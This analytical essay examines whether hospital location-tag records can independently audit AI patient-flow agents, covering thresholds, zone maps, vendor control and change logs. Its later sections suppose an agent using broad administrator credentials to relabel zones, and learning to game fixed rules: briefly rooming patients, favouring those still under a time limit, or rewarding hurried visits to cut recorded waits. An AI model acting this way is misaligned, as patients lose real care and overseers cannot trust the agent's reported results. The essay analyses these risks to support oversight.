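A tag can time only some of these events. Suppose the invented patient is going home. His doctor finishes with him at 13:40, and he waits for a taxi until 13:58. The official time is 3 hours 40 minutes, so both of the location system's figures are wrong. If the hospital admits him instead, 3 hours 58 minutes is correct, and recording his departure when the timeout expires wrongly shows a breach. In the same-day care unit, the patient may not move when the clock stops.

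The English rule for walkouts deliberately uses the time staff find the patient missing, rather than the earlier time the patient left. Staff who enter the time they noticed an empty chair follow the rule, even if the patient had left long before, as in the American study of walkouts. If a hospital installed tags, it might treat an exit-timeout alert as the moment it found the patient missing, and its recorded visits would get shorter.

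Tests outside A&E cause a different problem. If a patient leaves A&E for a scan at 13:50 and goes straight on to a ward, the clock stops at 13:50, but if he returns to A&E to wait for a bed, it keeps running. The software can't determine which happened until sensors detect the tag again. If they miss his return, a stay that breached the four-hour limit is recorded as 3 hours 50 minutes.

In England, the most influential zone label is "ward". Moving a patient to an observation ward beside A&E stops the clock if that ward resembles an ordinary inpatient one. NHS England's minimum criteria include toilets and washing facilities, hot meals, secure storage, room for visitors to sit, and no public route through the area. A trolley in a corridor does not qualify. Beyond that, local managers decide after discussion with clinicians, and should seek outside advice if they are in doubt. Their decision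 determines whether a patient who moves to a borderline unit after 3 hours 50 minutes and stays until morning is recorded as meeting the four-hour standard or as waiting in A&E all night.

Hospitals also have some choice about which visits to include. In 2025–26, major A&E departments met the limit for 60.9% of attendances, while minor-injury units met it for about 97%. A trust, the organisation that runs a hospital, can include visits to a minor-injury unit that a private company runs on the same site, provided the two agree and only one of them reports the visits. Suppose a trust has 100,000 major attendances at 61% and adds 50,000 minor ones at 97%. Its overall figure rises to 73%, although no patient's recorded time has changed. The monthly return lists each type of department separately, so a careful reader can still work out the figure for major departments alone.

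National figures for four-hour performance also left out 14 trusts between May 2019 and May 2023, because those trusts had stopped reporting it while they tested alternative measures, according to NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions*.

### From one patient to a whole department

A change that moves everybody's recorded time by the same amount matters only for patients near the limit. For a small shift:

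change in the share over the limit ≈ share of patients per minute near the limit × shift in minutes

If about 1% of patients fall in each one-minute interval near the limit, a two-minute change in the recorded time moves about 2% of patients across it. In a department with 60,000 visits a year, that is about 1,200 visits.

Whether 1% per minute is realistic depends on the measure. If waits for a room were spread evenly between zero and 100 minutes, 1% would fall in each minute. Total stays vary much more. If they were spread evenly over eight hours, about 0.2% would fall in each minute, and a two-minute shift would change the result by about 0.4 percentage points. The share per minute could be far higher if departures bunch just before an official limit.

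England still has a standard of dealing with 95% of A&E attendances within four hours, but the government has also set lower interim targets. In March 2025, A&E departments had 2.4 million attendances and dealt with 75% of them within four hours. Reaching that month's target of 78% would have meant getting about 72,000 more patients through in time, the health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament (*Accident and Emergency Departments*, 2026). If 1% of visits ended in each minute just after the four-hour mark, taking three minutes off every recorded visit would have had the same effect on the figure. At 0.2% per minute, it would have taken 15 minutes.

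A year later, in March 2026, the gap was smaller, with performance at 77.1% against a target of 78%. Even at 0.2% per minute, a shift of four and a half minutes would close it, which is less than the invented hospital's exit timeout. No single setting governs every English hospital, so one edit couldn't make this change nationally. But each trust must also reach 82% by March 2027, according to NHS Providers, which represents trusts. At the same rate, a trust at 81% could get there with a five-minute shift.

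The formula doesn't work for zone labels and dwell thresholds, because changing these settings leaves most patients' recorded times the same and shifts a few by a lot. The effect depends on how many patients have the relevant pattern of movement. Suppose 4% of patients step briefly into a treatment room within the first hour but settle in one only after the hour has passed, on average 12 minutes after the brief entry. Raising the dwell threshold past the length of those brief entries increases the share of patients over the one-hour limit by four percentage points. The department's average wait rises by only about half a minute (0.04 × 12), so a manager who watched the average would barely notice the change.

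If a hospital scored a flow agent on the share of patients within a limit, any of these edits could change the score more than a modest improvement in care would.

### Correcting the record or flattering it

These settings need adjusting, and many adjustments make a record more accurate. If patients often wander into room 12 by mistake, a 30-second threshold produces false entries, and raising it to 120 seconds removes them. That correction also raises the invented patient's recorded wait from 52 minutes to 64, which makes the hospital look worse.

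Other corrections make a hospital look better. Suppose two departments record each departure at the end of a five-minute exit timeout, and both switch to recording it at the last read. Every recorded stay becomes five minutes shorter. In the first department, the last sensor is at the exit, so patients leave at the last read and the new times are accurate. In the second, patients spend their last five minutes in chairs that no sensor covers, so the old times happened to be accurate and the new ones leave out five minutes of waiting.

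The two departments' milestones can match each other both before and after the edits. Their raw reads can match too, because no sensor in either department detects anything after the last read. To find out which edit made the recorded departure times more accurate, someone would have to time patients as they leave. A third department could show the same drop in recorded stays without changing any settings if it got its patients out five minutes sooner.

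The person making the edit may not intend to make anyone look better. Both departments could sincerely say they made the change because a patient whose tag has disappeared has probably left. A hospital could also defend most of the settings in the first table individually. A manager could try several reasonable settings and keep the one with the best result without lying about any patient.

Choosing which errors to fix can bias a record even when every fix is correct. Suppose 20% of a department's visits are truly over the limit. False early entries make 4% of all visits look within the limit when they were over it, and missed reads make another 4% look over the limit when they were within it, so the recorded figure is still 20%. Staff then review only the visits recorded as over the limit and correct all the missed reads. The recorded figure falls to 16%, although an auditor would find every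 correction justified.

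## Who sets the rules, and who can change them?

Several groups choose the settings that affect a recorded waiting time, including the location vendor, the hospital's IT department, its health-record analysts and the managers who read the reports. Some of their changes are easy to trace, but others may leave no record.

The table shows who usually controls each layer. Hospitals rarely publish how they divide this work, so the middle column is based on vendors' manuals, tenders, research papers and the typical roles of hospital staff.

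| Layer | Who usually sets it | Does a change leave a trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor placement and sensitivity | The vendor's installers, then maintenance technicians | In service reports, if the contract requires them |
| Location engine | The vendor, through firmware and cloud updates | In release notes, if the vendor describes the change |
| Zone map | Hospital IT or a platform administrator | In some products |
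| Time thresholds | The vendor's defaults, then a platform administrator | In some products |
| Business rules | The vendor's starting set, then a platform administrator, often at the request of operations or command-centre staff | In some products |
| EHR mappings | The hospital's EHR analysts | Little public documentation |
| Report definitions | A government body for official measures, the hospital's own analysts for internal ones | Yes for official measures, often unclear for internal ones |

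### Sensors and calibration

Stanford's hospital launched its Midmark location system in late 2019, when it opened a new building. The installation team adjusted the sensors' sensitivity to suit the building's layout and materials. Patel and colleagues report that, apart from limited checks during installation, neither the hospital nor the vendor compared the logged events with what an observer saw. They relied on earlier research that found badge data closely matched direct observation, especially in patient rooms.

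When Vilendrer and colleagues used the system to follow nurses through 2020, they did not recheck its sensitivity, although nurses' work changed greatly that year. On the ward that took COVID-19 patients, average encounters per day shift fell from 22.4 before the pandemic to 8.9 while the hospital was introducing video calls. Much of this fall was probably real, because nurses made fewer but longer visits. But an isolation gown over a badge could also block its infrared signal, and rechecking the sensors could have shown whether this hid visits. Any loss of recorded visits was probably small, because total nursing time per patient changed by a similar amount on the COVID-19 ward and the comparison wards at most stages of the pandemic.

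Staff also control part of this layer, because they can choose not to wear a badge. In Stanford's emergency department, all 197 nurses wore one during the study, compared with 40 of 99 attending physicians and eight of 62 residents (doctors in training). Nurses had a reason to wear them, because the badges silenced device alarms when a nurse entered a room. If the hospital had recorded the start of an exam when a doctor's badge entered the room, it would have missed most exams by residents. Getting more residents to wear badges would then have changed the recorded waits for a doctor, without anyone editing a setting.

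After installation, the vendor's technicians may return to adjust or repair the equipment. UC Davis Health's *RTLS Preventive Maintenance Support Services* (2026) is a public tender from a Californian hospital group with 15,869 location and monitoring tags at more than 40 sites. Most of the work covers equipment tracking and temperature monitoring, but it also includes charging stations for patient-flow tags. The vendor must check location accuracy across zones, inspect the sensors and record the signal thresholds. It must also document any administrative changes it makes during maintenance and send service reports within seven business days.

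If the hospital keeps these records, it can compare the signal thresholds from one visit to the next. The comparison would not reveal whether somebody changed a threshold and then restored it between visits, or how a changed threshold affected patients' recorded times.

### Updates to the location engine

The vendor usually controls the code that calculates each tag's location. In its scope of work, UC Davis Health asks the maintenance vendor to check that every component runs approved firmware (the software built into devices) and to update it where necessary. The vendor needs the hospital's approval to run a full operational test, but the scope of work does not require approval for firmware updates.

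The vendor of a cloud system can change it without sending a technician. In Juniper's *November 29th 2018 Updates* (2018), the team behind Mist, a cloud platform for managing wireless networks and indoor location, told customers to expect new and updated features every week. Cisco (2017) likewise lists continuous feature development as a benefit of its cloud-based Asset Locator, in a configuration guide last revised in 2022. Neither company describes an update that changed a customer's recorded times, but a log of hospital administrators' actions would not normally include the vendor's changes to its own code.

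A hospital's contract could require notice of such changes. UC Davis Health's scope of work does not require the vendor to disclose when an update changes how the system calculates locations. Neither does IU Health's *Wireless, Cellular, Real Time Location System (RTLS), Radio Frequency Identification (RFID)*, a list of minimum terms for suppliers to an Indiana hospital group. IU Health wants the data and algorithms in these systems to be "demonstrably accurate and protected", but the list includes no accuracy test.

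### Zone maps and thresholds

IU Health requires suppliers to use maps and location information from its own construction and telecommunications departments, so the hospital controls how walls and room numbers appear on the map. Someone must still decide which rooms count as treatment rooms, and that may be a different team.

Cisco's Asset Locator is a general-purpose product that hospitals can use to track equipment. An administrator draws zones on a floor map. If the hospital opens Asset Locator through Cisco's wider platform, the floor maps synchronise automatically, so a new floor plan can appear in Asset Locator without anyone uploading it there.

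Cisco and its customers share control of some time limits. The software reports a tag as missing when it has received no signal from it for more than five minutes, and the guide describes no way to shorten that period. But an administrator can set how long the software waits to act once a rule's condition is true. Two hospitals with the same product could therefore receive the same alert after different delays.

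Juniper's *Set the Engagement Dwell Limits and Schedule for a Site* describes two settings on one page that affect the data very differently:

- **Dwell limits** sort visitors into categories on a graph. The administrator enters a minimum and maximum time for each category, in seconds, up to a limit of 24 hours. Juniper's example is a small shop that defines a customer as someone who stays between three and 30 minutes.
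- **The collection schedule** determines when the system gathers any zone data at all. It also governs the automatic messages that tell other software when a device enters or leaves a zone.

An analyst who disagrees with the dwell limits could re-sort the same visits using different limits, but could not recover events outside the collection schedule, because the system never recorded them. If a clinic schedules collection from 08:00 to 18:00 and a patient leaves at 18:40, her departure will be missing from the system and from any health record that depends on its messages. If patients who leave late have mostly had long visits, the clinic's average visit will look shorter than it is.

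### Business rules

Vendors have long let customers edit business rules. *Real-Time Method and System for Controlling Healthcare Delivery Processes* (Tenarvitz, Snowday and Tabberer, 2011), a US patent application that the location company Versus Technology filed in 2009, describes an existing rules engine as background to a new invention. The engine came with a set of rules for a specific application, and customers could manage the events and add custom rules based on their own processes.

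The invention uses the same rules to measure performance and trigger a response. Each rule represents the data expected from a process that is running optimally. The software compares incoming data with the rule and, if performance is unacceptable, takes corrective action such as sending an alert. Suppose a rule gives nurses 15 minutes to reach each patient after rooming. If someone changes the limit to 20 minutes, an 18-minute wait no longer triggers an alert or counts as underperformance. The main claim specifies that the rules are "predefined" but not whether the vendor or the hospital defines them.

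On Kontakt.io's current platform, only an Administrator in the Company Settings app can edit the rules that assign a status to a person or piece of equipment based on room type. The administrator of an individual tracking app can see the room types but cannot change them. According to *About user access to Company Settings*, the Company Settings role is not limited by campus or department, so a hospital group cannot use it to let each campus edit only its own rules. Cisco's software, by contrast, can restrict a role to particular departments, sites or categories of equipment.

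A status rule can also affect what the analytics include. Kontakt.io excludes the status "Unknown" from its analytics and intends it for accounts that have not finished setting up their rooms. Rules can assign this status, so an administrator could presumably apply it to a type of room and remove the time spent there from the results.

Control over the rules also depends on who assigns user roles. In Kontakt.io's *Platform roles overview*, a separate User Management Administrator does this. If a hospital uses single sign-on, where staff log in through the hospital's own identity system, that system supplies the roles and the IT department manages them there. Kontakt.io also keeps some control, because it must enable the role that manages access to its apps containing patients' health information. Some older accounts gained separate roles for each app only with the *December 2025 Update for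 accounts using legacy User Management* (2025).

Kontakt.io has a second editor, Policy Foundry, for rules that respond to events such as a tag entering or leaving a place. These rules, called policies, can send a text message, an email or a message to another computer system. *About user access to Policy Foundry* says that Administrators can create, edit, pause or delete a policy, while Users can only view policies and their activity. Pausing a policy could matter as much as editing it, because any record that depended on its messages would have a gap.

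### The health record and the reports

The health record maps locations to milestones using its own rules. Epic, for example, links surgical events to types of unit. Analysts in the hospital's IT department usually maintain these mappings, sometimes with the location vendor's help.

Public documents about location systems give little information on whether changes to these mappings are recorded. Health records normally log who opens or edits a patient's chart, but a mapping change can alter the milestones of every future patient without anyone editing a chart.

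Report definitions are the last set of rules to be applied. CMS and NHS England publish their definitions, so outsiders can see when the official rules change. For internal reports, a hospital's analysts may choose the time limits and exclusions themselves. The Stanford researchers published their merge window, but a manager's dashboard may not show the settings used to produce its figures.

### What change logs record

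A useful change log would show who changed a setting, when, and the old and new values. Some products provide most of this. Juniper's *Monitor Administrator Activities (Audit Logs)* describes a log that records the administrator's name, the time, and a short description of each action, such as an update to a zone or to a site's settings. The administrator can open further details for some actions.

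The standard log covers only the past 180 days, so a hospital that reports by calendar year would no longer see an edit from early January when the year ended. Juniper's *Audit Logs* describes a longer-term version that shows the values before and after a change, but this is part of an analytics product with its own licence requirements. Since October 2022, customers have also been able to send the old and new values automatically to another system, according to Mist's *Product Updates*. A hospital could keep its own copy this way for as long as it liked.

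Other logs contain less. Kontakt.io's *The Policy Foundry Activity Log* lists columns for the row number, the policy's ID and name, and the date and time of an event, but none for who edited a policy or what its previous settings were. The log is therefore better suited to checking when a policy acted than to finding out who changed it. Kontakt.io's instructions for editing a status rule end with saving the new values and don't mention a record of the old ones.

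According to Cisco's guide, administrators can modify rules "at any time", but the instructions for doing so do not mention a history of edits. Cisco advertises an audit trail for alerts, but this is a poor substitute because a rule that only updates a piece of equipment's status does not create an alert.

A log may also fail to identify the editor. Ubisense, another location vendor, warns that its audit log will show "default" instead of user names unless the customer has set up the necessary security. Without that setup, an investigator could see that somebody had edited the system but would need other evidence to find out who.

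Kontakt.io or Cisco may keep a history of rule changes that customers can request, even though their documentation doesn't describe one. But a hospital choosing a system cannot rely on an undocumented feature unless it writes the feature into the contract.

### Access to raw reads

A change log can show that a dwell threshold rose from 30 to 120 seconds on a given date. To work out which patients' recorded times changed, someone would also need the raw reads, or at least the stays as they were before the software applied the threshold.

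The Stanford researchers had less complete data, because the location system had already dropped the shortest events. For the ward study, staff identities and every event outside patient rooms were also removed before the analysts received the data. These steps protected nurses' privacy and still let the researchers answer their own questions. But the analysts could not have used the file to check where a nurse was between two visits, or whether the system had mistakenly placed her in the corridor.

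Contracts could guarantee access to raw reads, but the available hospital documents do not clearly do so. UC Davis Health asks for maintenance metrics in spreadsheet format, but its scope of work does not mention exporting raw reads. The vendor must also remove or archive "stale, duplicate, or decommissioned" tags. If the vendor deletes a tag's history along with its entry, nobody can later reconstruct the movements of the patient who wore it.

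JPS, a public hospital system in Texas, issued a tender for a cloud-based platform that would share data with Epic and other systems. The tender limited data access to JPS's own authorised staff. This protects confidentiality but leaves open whether those staff can obtain the raw tag reads or only the finished events. An outside auditor would also need the hospital's authorisation.

IU Health's terms require suppliers to help detect cloned tags, duplicate tag numbers and unauthorised changes to the values stored on a tag. These checks could catch someone who copied a patient's tag, but not an administrator who used a valid login to reclassify a hallway as a treatment area, because both the tag and the login would be genuine. The terms do not require suppliers to log changes to business rules or to give the hospital raw reads.

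### How a flow agent could gain influence

Kontakt.io's Patient Flow Agent runs on the same platform as the company's location data. The agent predicts bed availability and discharge times, suggests or starts actions to speed up discharge, and tracks the outcomes, according to *Kontakt.io Launches Patient Flow AI to Set a New Standard* (2026). 24x7 Magazine's *Kontakt.io Launches AI-Powered Hospital Operations Suite* describes a separate product, Patient Journey Analytics, that combines location and health-record data and is the foundation for the company's agents. *Kontakt.io Introduces Access Agent to Boost Outpatient Clinic Efficiency* describes another agent, for outpatient clinics, that identifies "key visit milestones" based on which staff are in a room and when.

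Kontakt.io's announcement of the Patient Flow Agent does not mention the agent editing location rules. An agent from any vendor could still gain influence over those rules in several ways.

**Administrator credentials.** A hospital might give an agent a powerful account because setting up a narrow one takes longer. Kontakt.io's platform has accounts for outside software, called integration API clients, with separate roles from human users. The company's overview of roles does not list what each of these roles can do, so a hospital would have to check whether any of them can change a rule. An agent could also operate the settings page through a staff member's login. Juniper's longer-term log might help expose this, because it records the IP address and type of software behind each action as well as the user's name.

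Suppose a manager tells a software assistant that can edit the rules, "Stop counting people who just walk through room 12." The assistant raises the dwell threshold for every treatment room from 30 to 120 seconds. The manager has approved the aim but may not realise that the change also applies to 40 other rooms and lengthens some patients' recorded waits.

An agent may be able to change when a rule applies without having permission to edit the rule. In Cisco's software, a rule can depend on an attribute of a piece of equipment, such as its status, or apply only to one category. An agent that can edit an item's attributes or category could therefore make a rule start or stop applying to that item. A patient-tracking system with similar rules would have the same weakness if the agent could edit patients' categories.

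An agent with read-only access can still influence the rules by recommending changes that staff accept. It might report that many patients receive treatment in hallway chairs and propose relabelling the chairs as treatment spaces. The suggestion could be reasonable, and a busy administrator might approve it without timing any patients. If the agent's developers tune it to reduce recorded waits, it may suggest corrections that shorten them more often than corrections that lengthen them. The change log would show the administrator's name beside each edit, but not that the agent had proposed it or which other errors the agent had left out.

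## Is the record still independent when the agent's operator or vendor owns the rules?

A record is independent of a party if that party cannot alter its content, either by editing entries or by choosing the rules that produce them. Tags meet only part of this test, for these reasons:

1. A record can check a flow agent only if it would look bad when the agent does badly.
2. A location-derived milestone depends on what the sensors detect, on the software that turns detections into milestones, and on who chooses the settings for that software.
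3. Anyone who controls one of these can change the milestone without getting a patient treated any sooner.
4. The record is therefore independent of the agent, its operator and its vendor only if none of them controls the sensors, the software or the choice of settings.
5. Tags can take the detections out of their hands, but not the software or the choice of settings.

It follows that a milestone isn't independent just because it came from a tag.

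Running the software and choosing its settings are separate powers. If a hospital hires an outside firm to run the software but its own flow team supplies the settings, the team could still relabel a hallway chair as a treatment space, even if the firm calculates every milestone faithfully. If a regulator fixed the settings and the vendor ran the software, the vendor could still change the code.

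Even with tags, a hospital or vendor can sometimes influence the detections themselves. Nurses decide whether a patient wears a wristband, and a vendor may be able to reconfigure the hardware remotely. According to the *Kio Staff Safe Introduction and Setup Guide*, for example, Kontakt.io's gateways send firmware and configuration updates to its tags and sensors over the air.

A reader sees only the resulting waiting time and can't tell from it whether the owner adjusted the settings. Someone could object to step 4 that control does no harm unless somebody uses it, and an owner who never touches the settings may well produce an accurate record. But the reader couldn't confirm that the record was accurate, just as a customer can't check a shopkeeper's scales by weighing the goods on them again.

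Independence also depends on who is being judged. Suppose a hospital uses one company's agent and another company's tags, and the hospital's flow team operates the agent and edits the location rules. The record is then independent evidence about the agent's vendor, which has no access to it, but not about the flow team.

### Two companies that sell both the agent and the measurements

Kontakt.io's Patient Flow Agent shares a platform with the company's own tags, sensors and location software. The agent acts on patient flow and also "tracks outcomes". Several hospitals were piloting it in January 2026, according to *Kontakt.io Launches Patient Flow AI to Set a New Standard*.

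In *How Patient Flow Agent Uses RTLS Data to Reduce Length of Stay*, Isobel Handler, a product director at the company, gives the example of software that can alert a patient's doctor when location and health-record data show that the patient has gone 24 hours without meaningful care. If the doctor can't visit within a set time, such as four hours, the software can notify a more senior colleague. The location data therefore help determine both when the agent acts and whether its action worked.

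TeleTracking has a similar range of products. It launched Decision IQ in November 2025, with University of Louisville Health in Kentucky as an early adopter (TeleTracking, 2025). Decision IQ uses a "computational twin", a software model of the hospital. According to TeleTracking's *Informed Decisions at Every Level*, the twin forecasts demand and tests strategies, and Decision IQ then puts discharges in the order that best relieves pressure across the hospital. Staff decide whether to activate a strategy.

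The table shows which products each company sells for each job. TeleTracking's *Location IQ®* (2024) describes its location system, and TeleTracking's help centre lists Data IQ as its tool for data and accountability.

| Job | Kontakt.io | TeleTracking |
|---|---|---|
| Locating patients | Tags, sensors and AI Location Engine | Location IQ |
| Detecting departures | Rapid Room Turnover | AutoDischarge |
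| Directing patient flow | Patient Flow Agent | Decision IQ |
| Reporting performance | Patient Journey Analytics | Data IQ |

A hospital does not have to buy every product in a column. TeleTracking says Decision IQ uses "throughput data" but does not mention tags, so the product may also work with milestones that staff enter by hand. Still, both companies promote the idea of a single record. Kontakt.io's *Patient Journey* calls the company a hospital's "single source of truth" on patient locations, and TeleTracking's *Integrated Patient Flow Across the Care Continuum* uses almost the same phrase for its platform.

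When a company sells these products together, a hospital asking whether the agent works may get its answer from the company that sold the agent. Selling them together is ordinary business and is not evidence that either company has adjusted a record in its own favour.

TeleTracking has also brought in other companies. Faculty's *Frontier at the Frontline* describes Decision IQ as the first product of a partnership in which Faculty, an AI company, runs its own platform inside TeleTracking's systems. In June 2025, TeleTracking announced a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir. *Palantir + TeleTracking Partner to Power Smarter Hospital Operations* (Pennic, 2025) reports that the companies planned to combine TeleTracking's operational data with Palantir's software and to "automate operational processes". A year later, TeleTracking built on that partnership to extend its platform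 to outpatient referrals (TeleTracking, 2026).

Jonathan Jungck, Palantir's lead architect for US healthcare, played down the automation at a 2026 conference. Kersting's *From Data to Decisions* quotes him as saying, "Most of the time, it's about recommendations." If staff must approve each recommendation, they can stop a bad one, but their approval doesn't make the later measurement independent, because the waiting times still come from the same platform.

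The extra partners don't make the record independent either. Faculty and Palantir both benefit if TeleTracking's products appear to work. Faculty helped build Decision IQ and also published the case study of its use in Louisville, *Helping Patients Get Home Faster*.

### Two records that agree because one feeds the other

Comparing an agent's entries with tag data is useful when the agent types the entries and the patient's movement produces the tag data. The two records are no longer independent when the location system fills in the health record automatically. *Epic RTLS integration with Kontakt.io* describes automatic transfers and discharges, and Midmark sends milestone times to Epic. In both cases the times in the health record come from the location system, so comparing them with tag data mostly shows that the connection between the two systems works.

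Suppose a hospital's zone map treats the lobby as outside the building. A patient with a discharge order goes down to the lobby at noon to meet her son, returns to her room to pack, and leaves at 14:00. The location software records her departure at noon and sends that time to the health record. The agent's outcome report uses it too, so all three show the same wrong time. If a nurse had entered the discharge time by hand, she might have put 14:30. That would also have been wrong, but the mismatch with the location software would have given somebody a reason to ask what happened.

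The false discharge could even keep the location record from showing that it was false. Kontakt.io's connection to Epic can automatically unlink a tag from a patient at discharge. If it did so at noon, later detections of the tag in her room would no longer be linked to her name.

Suppose two systems each give the wrong answer 10% of the time when asked whether a patient has left. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time (1 in 82). If one system copies the other, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence.

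Most hospitals will fall between these extremes, because much of the health record doesn't come from tags. If a nurse records giving the patient a tablet at 13:20, that entry conflicts with a milestone that has the patient leaving at noon. But a performance report calculated from milestone times won't include the tablet, so somebody would have to look for the conflict.

A computer model of the hospital can also agree with the record only because it was built from that record. If the software marks a bed as ready whenever the cleaning cart leaves the room, a model built from those records will learn that cleaning ends when the cart leaves. Its forecasts could then closely match the recorded times even when beds are still dirty. TeleTracking builds its model, called a digital twin, from the hospital's own data, and Kontakt.io also describes its agent as working from a "digital twin". Either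 twin could predict the record accurately even if the record is wrong.

### How the rules can come to favour the agent

An agent that can edit the rules is the most direct threat to the record's independence. If its developers tune it to reduce recorded waits, it can do so by relabelling a zone.

Neither Kontakt.io nor TeleTracking describes its product as editing location rules, but an agent's own settings can raise a similar problem. According to *What Happens When Care Progression is Delayed?*, hospitals can tune the Patient Flow Agent's discharge targets and alert thresholds for each site and unit. The agent also learns from results, including how long tasks take, and adjusts its output. Kontakt.io claims on the same page that the agent reduces avoidable delays by 40%.

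Such a figure depends on what counts as a delay. Suppose a request for a specialist counts as delayed after four hours, and somebody raises the limit to six because staff complain about too many alerts. The number of reported delays would fall even if every patient waited as long as before. A hospital would need to know whether the same threshold triggers alerts and defines delays in the report.

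The agent's operator may have stronger reasons than the agent to adjust the rules. In *The CARE Framework*, Varghese (2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI command centre at roughly $10 million or more. He advises hospital leaders to review bed waits, boarding hours and discharges before noon daily, and to make named people responsible for improving them. This is sensible management, but it can leave the person who must improve a number free to request changes to the rules used to calculate it.

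Many hospitals have a discharge lounge, where patients who no longer need a bed wait for medicines or a lift home. Suppose a flow team, six months into an expensive contract, asks an administrator to add the lounge to the list of discharge locations. The request is reasonable because the patient's bed is free. Recorded discharges before noon would rise immediately, and the annual review might credit the agent for the increase. Varghese warns that bed status and discharge readiness can be "shaped by local workflow pressures", and recommends standard definitions and audit checks before hospitals rely on such data.

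A vendor can influence the record without changing a hospital's settings after installation, because it writes the hospital's initial rules. Kontakt.io's claims about length of stay show how much one such rule could matter. In January 2026, the company claimed that its agent reduces length of stay "by full days". In February, *Kontakt.io Unveils Next-Generation AI Solutions to Re-ViVE Care Operations* claimed a reduction of at least 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours. Handler writes that the agent lets 10% of patients go home a day sooner. That averages 0.1 days across all patients, so "full days" may describe only the patients who benefit. Kontakt.io does not explain in any of these sources how it measured the reduction.

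The company estimates in *The ROI on Discharge Automation* that its separate discharge product records a departure time about 90 minutes, or 0.06 days, earlier than the nurse's entry. If a hospital calculates length of stay from the recorded discharge, switching to the product's time would lower the reported average by about 0.06 days, even if patients left no earlier than before.

The order of installation affects how much credit the agent gets. In *Improve Bed Availability and Reduce Unnecessary Days*, Kontakt.io presents the discharge product as the natural starting point and the agent as the next step. If a hospital compared the agent's results with figures from before it had either product, more than half of a 0.1-day improvement could come from the new timestamp rather than the agent. The hospital could avoid this by starting the comparison after the discharge product was in place.

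The same timestamp could increase the number of discharges recorded before noon, which Kontakt.io claims its agent raises by up to 25%. A patient who leaves at 11:30 but whose nurse finishes the paperwork at 13:00 would count as a morning discharge instead of an afternoon one. A default timestamp can be more accurate than the one it replaces and still make a product look more effective in a before-and-after comparison.

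TeleTracking gave no outcome figures when it launched Decision IQ. At the 2026 conference, its co-chief executive Chris Johnson said a Tennessee health system had cut its average stay by a full day through hundreds of small improvements. This too is a company claim, and Kersting does not report how the reduction was measured. Varghese cautions that such results do not prove a command centre caused the improvement, because hospitals often change staffing and redesign processes when they open one.

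The record can also drift unintentionally. Suppose a team tries ten revisions to its rules in a year. Each is equally likely to raise or lower the recorded share of late patients by one percentage point, and on balance they make the record no more accurate. If the team kept all ten, their effects would tend to cancel out. But the team reverses revisions that raise the figure, because they look like mistakes, and keeps those that lower it, because they look like successful fixes. On average, five revisions remain and the recorded share falls by five percentage points with no change in care.

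Nobody in this example has lied, and each person may believe that the revision they reversed was faulty. Interviewing them would turn up nothing suspicious, so an auditor would have to compare the revisions the team kept with the ones it dropped.

### An agent that learns to satisfy a fixed rule

Locking the settings would prevent these edits, but an agent can also improve its score by changing what patients and staff do. Suppose the recorded wait ends once a patient has spent two minutes in a treatment room. An agent that assigns rooms could send each patient into a free room for three minutes, then back to the hallway to make space for the next. Recorded waits would fall, with accurate sensors and unchanged rules, but no patient would see a doctor sooner.

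Nurses would probably refuse to shuttle patients around like this. They might not notice if an agent gave the next room to a patient who had waited 55 minutes instead of an equally sick patient who had waited 70. With a 60-minute limit, the second patient's visit has already failed, but the first patient's can still pass. If the agent's developers reward it for good recorded results, it will tend to repeat whatever it did before them, so it can learn to favor the first patient without knowing the rule.

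Some current products use rules that a brief visit could satisfy. Handler writes that a doctor's proximity to a patient, detected through a badge, can show whether a specialist consultation "actually occurred". The software can alert the specialist's department, track the response through the badge, and notify the department's chief if the response takes too long. To avoid that, a specialist could stop at the bedside for a minute and return later for the real consultation. If the agent learned from completion times alone, it could rate an alert that led to a hurried visit above one that led to a careful visit an hour later.

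Kontakt.io's *Nurse Call Cancellation* clears a patient's call as soon as a nurse's badge enters the room and records that moment as the response. A nurse may come in, learn that the patient needs help getting to the toilet, and leave to find a colleague. The record then shows a prompt response and no outstanding call, although the patient is still waiting. Kontakt.io calls the timestamp "high-integrity". That may be true as a record of when the nurse entered, but it doesn't establish when the patient got help.

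Room use has a similar weakness. *Kontakt.io introduces AI agent for health systems* (Debbarma, 2025) describes the company's Access Agent, which assigns patients to exam rooms in outpatient clinics and also tracks how much the rooms are used. The company's chief executive says it typically raises use from about 30% to nearly 50%. An agent scored on occupied rooms could achieve this by moving patients into exam rooms early and leaving them to wait there. Early feedback from pilot hospitals suggests that Access Agent instead assigns a room only when a clinician is ready, but the percentage of time that rooms are occupied couldn't distinguish between the two.

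### The case for letting the vendor measure

Manual entry isn't independent either. The nurses who enter the times work on the wards being measured, and they often enter them late, as in the Wisconsin operating rooms. Kontakt.io says that when a nurse cancels a call by hand, the timestamp records when she reached the bedside panel, which may be long after she arrived. Automatic timestamps remove both that delay and any temptation to enter a flattering time.

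This is a strong argument for sensors, but sensors also replace many small influences on the record with a few large ones. To falsify a month of typed times, dozens of nurses would have to enter false times day after day, and some would probably object. With sensors, one administrator can affect every later visit by changing a threshold. An auditor can examine one setting more easily than thousands of typed entries, but only if the auditor can see the setting and its history.

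Vendors also know their equipment best. One version of Kontakt.io's system locates a tag to within 15–30 feet after a delay of 3 to 60 seconds, and another identifies the room in under five seconds. An outsider who didn't know this might choose a 30-second dwell threshold that the slower version can't apply reliably, so hospitals should want the vendor's advice on settings. But an engineer needs more than knowledge of the sensor to judge when a doctor has finished an exam, and outsiders can test a vendor's claims without matching its expertise. Kontakt.io says that its room sensors produce "no false positives", for example, and an observer with a notebook and a synchronised clock could check that in an afternoon.

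A more technical defence is that an imperfect rule can still show a trend, and that for many management decisions a consistent measure is more useful than a perfect one that keeps changing. If software records every departure five minutes late, the error cancels out when a hospital compares this year with last year. The Michigan eye clinic could similarly compare averages from an error-prone system.

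This defence works only if the error stays the same, which unchanged settings don't guarantee. A vendor can update cloud software without changing the settings, and TeleTracking (2024) advertises "immediate feature updates" as a benefit of the cloud version of its capacity software. The agent can also change the error by changing how patients move. A system that misses stays shorter than two minutes would miss few in a department where patients rarely change rooms, but many more once an agent starts moving patients often. A hospital that buys its tags and its agent together has no earlier tag data to compare with, so its "before" figures may come from what nurses typed in.

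Customers have good reason to want accurate records. If the software marks a dirty bed as ready, a porter arrives with a patient and nowhere to put her, and the ward complains within minutes. A vendor whose records often caused such problems would lose business. TeleTracking's platform is in more than 900 hospitals, according to Kersting, so the company has a reputation to protect.

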